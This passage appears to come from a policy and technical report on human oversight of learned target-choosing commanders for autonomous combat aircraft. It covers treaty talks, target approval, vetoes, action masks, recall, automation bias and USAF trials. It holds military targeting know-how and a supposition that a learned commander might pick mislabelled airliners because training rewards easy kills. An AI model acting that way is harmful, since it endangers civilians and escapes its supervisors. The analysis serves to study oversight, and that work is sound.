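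A commander that chooses the target probably makes it harder to foresee which opponent an aircraft will attack. That alone might not make the system unpredictable in the Red Cross's sense, which concerns a weapon's effects. If every candidate is an enemy fighter that the pilot may lawfully attack, uncertainty about which one is shot down first is mostly a tactical matter. It is much more serious not to know whether the aircraft will leave the area or attack something other than an enemy fighter, and a nearest-opponent rule prevents neither.

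### The November 2026 conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts specific weapons. Its 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Before the conference, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that states would discuss a possible basis for a future agreement.

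JURIST reports that the conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument", and that states will decide afterwards whether it is binding.

Most of the governments taking part wanted more, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counts 98 supporters in its announcement *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

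The convention works by consensus, so a few countries were enough to stop them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two o'clock on the final morning of the conference, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", but Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, concludes that governments serious about the issue will have to pursue it elsewhere.

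The UN General Assembly could also start treaty negotiations, and because it decides by majority, it would not need the consent of every military power. In December 2024, it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. In November 2025, its disarmament committee approved another by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia both against. Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. Those might not include the countries that build the most advanced combat aircraft.

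No treaty yet settles whether approving a group of aircraft counts as selecting a target. The expert group could settle the question by 2028, but any member state can block an answer.

### The case for a human decision on each attack

People who want tighter rules often ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase the Red Cross used when it criticised the conference's outcome. The phrase has no agreed definition, and neither do the official alternatives. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A government could accept any of these phrases and still disagree with its allies about whether a pilot may approve a whole flight at once.

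The strictest interpretation requires a person to decide on each attack. Its supporters argue that the law of war requires judgments based on the facts at the time, such as whether an aircraft is still a threat and who else is nearby. They also want someone to be answerable for each death. If a pilot authorizes attacks in an area and the software attacks the wrong aircraft ten minutes later, the pilot, the programmer and the officer who approved the system can each blame the others.

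Amoroso and Tamburrini would make close human control the default but allow looser supervision in limited cases, such as defence against incoming missiles.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in 2018. They argue that people have meaningful control of a system if two conditions hold. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to its users, and at least one person must understand what it can do and accept responsibility for the results. Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack.

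By this test, replacing the learned policy's choice of target with the nearest-opponent rule improves human control in one way and may weaken it in another. Any pilot can understand the rule and take responsibility for using it. But the rule depends only on distance, and a pilot would also care about which opponent is the most dangerous, which is flying away and which is about to fire on a friendly aircraft. A commander that chooses targets can take account of more of these things, but it is harder to understand.

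### The case for judgment at design and deployment

Others argue that a person can exercise enough judgment before the attack begins. Officers decide what the software may attack, where and for how long, and testers check that it keeps to those limits. On this view, a pilot who checks what is in an area before allowing attacks there has made a real decision about the use of force, even without picking each target.

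Militaries already rely on decisions of this kind. Just Security mentions the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. Its operators chose the area and the type of target, and the drone found the particular radar.

The law can support both positions. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. What this requires depends largely on what counts as one attack. If a whole operation in an area is one attack, one careful decision by the pilot could be enough. If each missile is a separate attack, someone may have to verify each target. Countries that have not joined the Protocol, such as the United States, face the same question when they apply their own rules.

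A decision made at deployment can go out of date quickly. Suppose a pilot checks a 100 by 100 km area, finds no civilian aircraft, and approves attacks there for ten minutes. An airliner at 450 knots covers 139 km in that time, so it could be outside the area during the check and fly all the way across before the approval expires. A two-minute approval would be safer because the airliner could cover only 28 km, but the pilot would have to renew it five times as often.

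The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. That limits how long an old decision stays in force, but it does not ensure that the decision is still right.

Judgment at the design stage also depends on developers following the rules. A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that Pentagon weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). This doesn't show that any of the weapons were unsafe, but it weakens the argument that careful design can replace a decision in the air.

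For people who accept human judgment at deployment as sufficient, the nearest-opponent rule has an advantage because the pilot can foresee its next choice. With a learned selector, the pilot has to rely on tests other people ran earlier, possibly in different conditions.

### Are aircraft easier targets to get right?

Some people who worry about autonomous weapons might accept them more readily in air combat. An enemy fighter is a military target by its nature, while a truck or a building may be civilian, military or both, depending on how people use it. Airspace also contains far fewer objects than a city, and most airliners broadcast their identity and follow known routes. A missile that hits a fighter at high altitude is much less likely to kill bystanders than a bomb in a street, although falling wreckage could still kill people on the ground.

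The case is easier still if the enemy aircraft has no crew, because the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person is then much weaker.

But the law protects military medical aircraft and aircrew who have parachuted from an aircraft in distress. A crippled fighter trying to get home is usually still a lawful target, but a human pilot might decide to let it go. The nearest-opponent rule makes no exception for damaged aircraft, and neither of the Swiss commanders is told whether an opponent is damaged.

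The main reply is that both people and machines misidentify aircraft. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army helicopters at close range over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. In 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after the battery's computer classified the jet as an incoming missile.

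These cases support different conclusions. The F-15 pilots saw the helicopters themselves and chose to fire, so having a human decide on each attack doesn't guarantee the right target. But software could repeat the same mistake across a whole team of aircraft before anyone noticed.

An invented example shows how much depends on identification. Suppose an area contains 4 enemy aircraft and 20 neutral ones, and the software labels each correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it has an 18 per cent chance of labelling at least one neutral aircraft as hostile. On average, about 5 per cent of the aircraft labelled hostile are neutral.

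A pilot who chooses a target from the same labels would be subject to the same 5 per cent error. Human approval makes the attack safer only if the pilot has some other information, such as a flight plan, a radio call or a view of the aircraft, and enough time to use it.

How the system picks targets could then affect how dangerous a mistaken label is. Under the nearest-opponent rule, an aircraft would attack a mislabelled airliner only if it were the closest target. A learned commander might choose the airliner over closer targets, because training rewards kills and an aircraft that flies straight and never shoots back is easy to kill. The commander could also learn to avoid such aircraft, but only if the simulator contained neutral traffic and penalised attacks on it. The Swiss simulator has no neutral aircraft, so its results can't show whether a commander that chooses targets would seek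 out mislabelled airliners or avoid them.

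## How can a person oversee a commander that picks targets?

In a dogfight, a commander that picks targets gives orders too quickly for a person to approve each one. A person could instead approve the targets, limit them in advance, or call the aircraft back.

### How many approvals a minute?

In the Swiss two-dimensional study, an order lasts at most ten simulation steps. A step probably lasts one second, so the commander would give each aircraft at least six orders a minute. A person approving every order would have to approve at least 18 a minute for three aircraft and 60 for ten. These numbers rise when events such as the loss of an aircraft cut orders short.

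Exempting escape orders would hardly help, because 87 per cent of the best commander's orders are attacks. It would help much more to ask the person only when an aircraft gets a new target. Selmonaj and colleagues did not publish how often that happens, but rough estimates are possible:

| What the person approves | Three aircraft | Ten aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Every order | 18 per minute | 60 per minute |
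| Every attack order | 16 | 52 |
| Every new target, if orders vary at random | 8 | 26 |
| Every new target, if aircraft keep their targets | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Each opponent once, for the whole team | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The third row assumes that each order is independent of the one before and that 30 per cent of attacks go to the second-nearest opponent. The fourth assumes that an aircraft keeps the same target until the target is destroyed. In the last two rows, the team destroys every opponent, loses no aircraft and uses the full time limit, which is 500 steps for three aircraft and 1,000 for ten. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, every figure in the table is ten times higher.

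If a person needs five seconds to check a target, approving 18 orders a minute would take 90 seconds of every minute, which is impossible. Approving eight a minute would take 40 seconds and leave little time for anything else. Even when the average rate is low, there is a rush at the start, when ten aircraft all need their first target and the checks take 50 seconds.

The commander identifies opponents only by their rank in distance, so the program would have to translate each order into a named aircraft before showing it to anyone.

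### More time at long range

Combat beyond visual range gives a person more time to check targets than a dogfight does. Two fighters flying towards each other, each at 500 knots, take about two minutes to close from 50 nautical miles to 16, the launch distance in the *BVR Sim* example. In that time, one person could check more than 20 targets at five seconds each. In a dogfight, the same two fighters would close 5 km in less than ten seconds.

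At long range, the person may know less about the enemy, so a five-second check might take thirty seconds. Long range is still the better place for human approval, because the person can use the time before launch to get more information.

### One fight under different forms of oversight

Suppose three blue aircraft face three red ones. The commander's probabilities for each order are as follows (all numbers are invented):

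| | Escape | Attack the nearest | Attack the second-nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 1 | 10% | Red 1: 30% | Red 2: 60% |
| Blue 2 | 20% | Red 2: 50% | Red 3: 30% |
| Blue 3 | 15% | Red 3: 25% | Red 2: 60% |

If the program takes the most probable order for each aircraft, all three attack Red 2. The next table shows how different forms of oversight would change this. The last column gives the number of combinations of orders that the team could carry out without further consent from a person.

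| Oversight | Blue 1 | Blue 2 | Blue 3 | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Red 2 | Red 2 | Red 2 | 27 |
| Approval of each target | Asks for Red 2 | Asks for Red 2 | Asks for Red 2 | 1 (all escape) |
| Veto within ten seconds | Red 2 unless vetoed | Red 2 unless vetoed | Red 2 unless vetoed | 27, after the delay |
| List that leaves out Red 2 | Red 1 | Red 3 | Red 3 | 8 |
| Area that leaves out Red 3 | Red 2 | Red 2 | Red 2 | 12 |
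| Person ranks Red 3 first | Red 2 | Red 3 | Red 3 | 27 |
| Recall | Escape | Escape | Escape | 1 |

### Approving or vetoing each target

If targets require approval, no aircraft attacks Red 2 until a person agrees. The person might notice that all three aircraft are set to attack the same target and send only one.

An aircraft has to wait while a person decides whether to approve its target, and the Swiss commander has no suitable order for this. The aircraft must either escape, which takes it away from the fight, or start the attack before anyone has approved it. The "engage" order from the group's three-dimensional system would work better, because the aircraft could move into position behind the enemy with its cannon locked while the person decides. Selmonaj and colleagues built the order for tactical reasons, and the policy that carries it out can still fire, so a separate mechanism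 would have to lock the cannon.

With a veto, the program shows the person its target, waits, and attacks unless the person objects. Suppose it waits ten seconds and the person needs five seconds to check each proposal. If all three blue aircraft propose Red 2 at the same moment, the person can check only two of the proposals, and the third attack goes ahead unchecked. With ten aircraft, eight attacks would go ahead unchecked.

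A longer window would allow more checks, but an enemy could come within cannon range during the wait. If the radio link breaks or the person is distracted, the attack goes ahead under a veto but not under approval. A designer could make a veto safer by requiring a working link and a sign that the person has looked at the target, but this would make it nearly the same as approval.

### Removing forbidden orders

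A permitted-target list moves the person's decision to an earlier moment. The person marks which opponents the team may attack, and the program removes all other attack orders from the commander's choices. Programmers call this action masking. If p(a) is the commander's probability for order a, and m(a) is 1 for a permitted order and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

p′(a) = m(a) · p(a) / Σ m(b) · p(b)

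where the sum runs over all the orders. Taking Red 2 off the list leaves Blue 1 with escape at 10 and Red 1 at 30, which become 25 and 75 per cent. The commander cannot order an attack on Red 2, however strongly its network favours one. Escape should always stay on the menu, because otherwise an aircraft with no permitted target nearby would have no orders left.

This is much firmer than a penalty in training, which discourages an order but does not rule it out.

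However, if the program draws orders at random, masking the attack on Red 2 also makes every aircraft in the example more likely to be ordered to escape. The chance rises from 10 to 25 per cent for Blue 1, from 20 to 40 for Blue 2, and from 15 to 38 for Blue 3. Red 2 can also still shoot, so the program should remove only the order to attack it and keep it in the commander's observation, so that the commander can still react to it.

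The mask covers only orders, so the program would need a second mask for firing. At each step, this mask could remove the low-level policy's option to fire whenever a forbidden aircraft is in the cone. Neither mask helps if the system has labelled a forbidden aircraft as permitted.

Some limits are harder to write as a list. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) separate limits that a program can check before a mission, such as staying out of closed airspace, from those that depend on how the mission turns out, such as not losing a crewed aircraft. For the second kind, they trained a model to estimate the risk of each plan and let the learned policy choose only plans whose estimated risk was acceptable. The policy could always choose to stand down.

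The tests simulated air strikes in a commercial wargame, with five scenarios, three training runs for each method and 8,000 training missions per run. An unrestricted policy broke a limit in 44 per cent of its test missions. The confined policy was the only learned one whose estimated violation rate stayed within the 5 per cent target in every case, and it earned about as much reward as the best other constrained method. It broke limits in 4 per cent of its training missions.

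The result is encouraging for masks on a target-choice commander, but the confined policy makes only one decision per mission, while a commander makes many, each of which changes the situation for the next. The confined policy was also trained under its restrictions, so it had learned to act within them. Adding a mask to an already trained Swiss commander would put it in situations it had not encountered in training.

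### Limits of area and time

A person can also let the commander choose freely inside a block of airspace for a few minutes. The program then masks attacks on any opponent outside the block, and masks all attacks when the time runs out. In the example, if Red 3 is outside the block, Blue 2 and Blue 3 each lose one order, and the number of combinations falls from 27 to 12. The most probable orders don't change, so this limit would not stop all three aircraft from chasing Red 2.

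The limit needs a margin because aircraft cannot stop. At 500 knots, an AC1 flying straight at the boundary needs about 2.9 km to turn away, and the slower-turning AC2 needs about 4.2 km. Training penalties like those at the edge of the Swiss map would not guarantee a turn in time, so a real system would need a separate controller that takes over and turns the aircraft.

This form of oversight needs little attention during the fight, so it suits large teams and broken radio links. But the person's information goes out of date as the fight continues. An enemy who works out where the boundary is could also fire from just outside it.

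### Ranking the opponents

A person could leave the geometry to the software and say only which opponents matter most. Suppose the person ranks Red 3 first because it is approaching a tanker aircraft that the commander has no data on. The software could triple the weight of every order to attack Red 3, then rescale the attack orders so that the chance of an escape order stays the same. Red 3 becomes the most probable target for Blue 2, at 51 per cent, and for Blue 3, at 47 per cent. Blue 1 still goes after Red 2, because Red 3 is not one of its two nearest opponents.

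One ranking covers the whole team, so the person's work does not grow with the number of friendly aircraft. The ranking also lets the person supply what the commander lacks without working out which aircraft can turn fastest. But it does not forbid anything, and if it is given a large weight, it can outweigh a good tactical reason for leaving an opponent alone. The designers would have to choose the weight by testing, or use the ranking as the opponents' values in a weapon-target assignment solver.

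### Recall to the escape policy

A recall masks every attack order at once. It is the simplest control to understand, and the program could trigger it automatically if the link fails.

Recalling the aircraft does not guarantee that they get home. Selmonaj and colleagues tested the escape policy against opponents using the most advanced fight policy. In fights of up to three against three, the escaping team lost no aircraft just over half the time, and it did worse in larger fights. Those tests also began with the teams in opposite halves of the map. An aircraft recalled mid-dogfight may already have an opponent behind it, and escaping could then be more dangerous than finishing the attack.

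Recalled aircraft can also keep shooting, because the escape policy can fire. A person who wants the shooting to stop needs to apply the trigger mask as well, which prevents an aircraft from firing in self-defence. Separate buttons for "leave" and "stop firing" would be sensible.

### What a supervisor gains and gives up

These methods involve a trade-off between the person's workload, how much the whole system can do, and how often it surprises the person. Approving every target reduces surprises but adds work. If the person instead gives the commander an area to clear, they have less to do but are surprised more often. Allowing only simple behaviour, such as attacking the nearest opponent, reduces both work and surprises, but the team may fight less well.

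Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that the person should be able to move between such arrangements, as a manager does with staff. They want the person and the software to share a model that breaks each task into smaller ones, so that the person can delegate all or part of a task. They expect this flexibility to improve awareness of the situation, balance the workload and raise performance.

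The Swiss system has part of such a model. The program uses "attack", "escape" and the names of opponents, which a pilot also understands. A pilot could delegate a whole fight or the attack on one aircraft, or could require approval before an attack on one opponent and leave the others to the commander. However, the system has no higher-level orders, such as "protect the tanker", that would connect a choice of target to a purpose.

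*Delegation Interfaces* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2006) points out that more automation can increase workload and training needs, and can leave operators less aware of what is going on. A pilot who has to watch three aircraft choose targets, remember which permissions are active and decide when to step in may be busier than one who only has to name a target.

### When people trust the advice too much

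Human approval protects against mistakes only if the person notices them. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students in a simulated flight task. One group had an automated aid that was usually right, and the other watched the instruments without help. When the aid failed to point out an event, the group with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the group without it. Some participants also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

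The experiment shows why a commander that is usually right can be hard to supervise. If 3 in every 100 proposed targets are wrong, a person will approve dozens of good ones between mistakes and may gradually stop looking closely. Trained pilots may do better than students, though, and checking a target on a screen is different from monitoring a row of instruments.

People can also trust software too little. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger. A person who rejects good targets loses the benefit of the commander, and a count of wrongful attacks would not include that failure.

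The person could choose a target before seeing the commander's proposal and then compare the two. This makes it harder to approve the commander's proposals without thinking, but it takes longer and would work only for the few decisions that matter most.

### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

A rough upper limit is

number of aircraft = time between decisions for one aircraft / time the person needs for each decision

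If each check takes five seconds, one person could approve every order for two aircraft that each receive a new order every ten seconds. If each aircraft needs a new target only once a minute, the limit rises to 12 aircraft. The formula excludes the time needed to switch attention between aircraft or handle several requests at once, so a realistic number would be lower.

In a similar task, a 2007 experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had people redirect cruise missiles in flight to new targets. Operators could manage up to about 12 missiles, and their performance dropped at 16. The missiles flew themselves and did not fight back, so a person could probably oversee fewer than 12 combat aircraft. That person may also have to fly their own aircraft.

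Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, argues that designers must make sure directing drones does not overwhelm pilots, and that pilots can keep control of the drones when a battle becomes chaotic (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). She thinks how well drones work with people will matter more than their weapons and sensors. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, expect people to supervise groups of uncrewed vehicles and take over by hand only occasionally. Taking over one aircraft could use up all the time the pilot had for the others.

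### The US Air Force's trials of AI-generated plans

The most relevant recent evidence comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants are battle managers, who coordinate many aircraft from a control room. In the first experiment, in 2025, they worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with new AI tools, according to ExecutiveGov. Because the AI tools came second, some of any improvement could come from practice.

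In the second experiment, the software and a human team matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told The War Zone that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's options would not have worked. One kind of mistake was picking an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover. Claude concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future.

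The official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025), reports that AI produced 30 times more options than the human team, a much larger gap than Claude's ten against three. The two may have counted different things, but either way, producing options was no longer the bottleneck. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At five seconds each, a person would need 25 minutes to look at all the solutions to one problem, longer than the human team took to make its own plans.

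In practice, the software would have to show only the few options it ranks highest. The person would then choose from that short list and might never see the option an experienced officer would have preferred.

The third experiment, in September 2025, had better results. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The comparison is between the best of several tools and a typical human result, so it probably overstates the usual difference, but the gap is large. Henley also reports that the operators trusted the tools more as the experiment went on. One initially sceptical lieutenant described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that people could build on.

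In May 2026, the Air Force connected three kinds of tool in sequence: one to identify what was in the area, one to match forces to it and one to write the plans. One captain said that they could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The Air Force was still analysing the data. Connecting tools also lets mistakes carry over from one to the next. If each of three tools were right 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 91 per cent of the time.

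Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later experiment that added mid-scenario changes to the rules of engagement. This is a useful test for a permitted-target list, which is reliable only if it is up to date. Henley gives no figures for how well the teams coped.

These experiments support using software to prepare plans for people to approve when they have minutes to decide. They do not show that a pilot could check targets every few seconds, and faster planning does not shorten the time a person needs to notice a bad option.

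### What tests would have to show

Before anyone relied on a target-choice commander within given limits, tests would have to show that it rarely breaks them. A clean record of a few fights is not enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is no higher than p, the number of trials without a single violation must be at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 59 trials for a limit of 5 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. The test needs more trials if any violations occur. Bagci and colleagues use the 5 per cent limit and ran 200 test missions for each policy in each scenario, so a policy could have at most four violations per scenario and still meet the limit with that confidence.

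The testers must also decide whether one trial is a new target, an order or a whole fight. A 1 per cent risk for each new target becomes a 5 per cent risk over a fight with five new targets. If the same risk applied independently to each of the 150 or more orders in a full-length fight of three against three, the chance of at least one violation would be at least 78 per cent.

A commander's results should be reported separately for each kind of situation. Bagci and colleagues give the example of a plan that never breaks a limit in one setting but breaks it 10 per cent of the time in another. If the two settings are equally common, the average is 5 per cent, and the plan appears to meet a 5 per cent target. One method they tested met its average target but broke limits almost four times as often as allowed in one scenario. A commander could similarly do well in even fights but fail whenever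 its team is outnumbered.

A commander that always ordered escape would never attack a forbidden aircraft, so the tests must also measure whether the commander wins. The fairest comparison would test a target-choice commander, an attack-or-flee commander and an assignment solver under the same limits, against opponents trained to exploit them. If the masks removed most of the benefit of learned target choice, we would have little reason to accept its extra uncertainty.

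The supervisors need testing too. Testers could mix wrong targets in with good ones at a low, realistic rate and count how many the supervisors catch while busy with their other work. Catching 29 out of 29 would show with 95 per cent confidence that they catch at least 90 per cent, provided the trials are independent. The same exercise should include broken links, late recalls and several requests at once, and compare the supervised team with people who pick the targets themselves.

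These results would apply only to the software version and team size tested, so changing either would require retesting both the software and the people supervising it.
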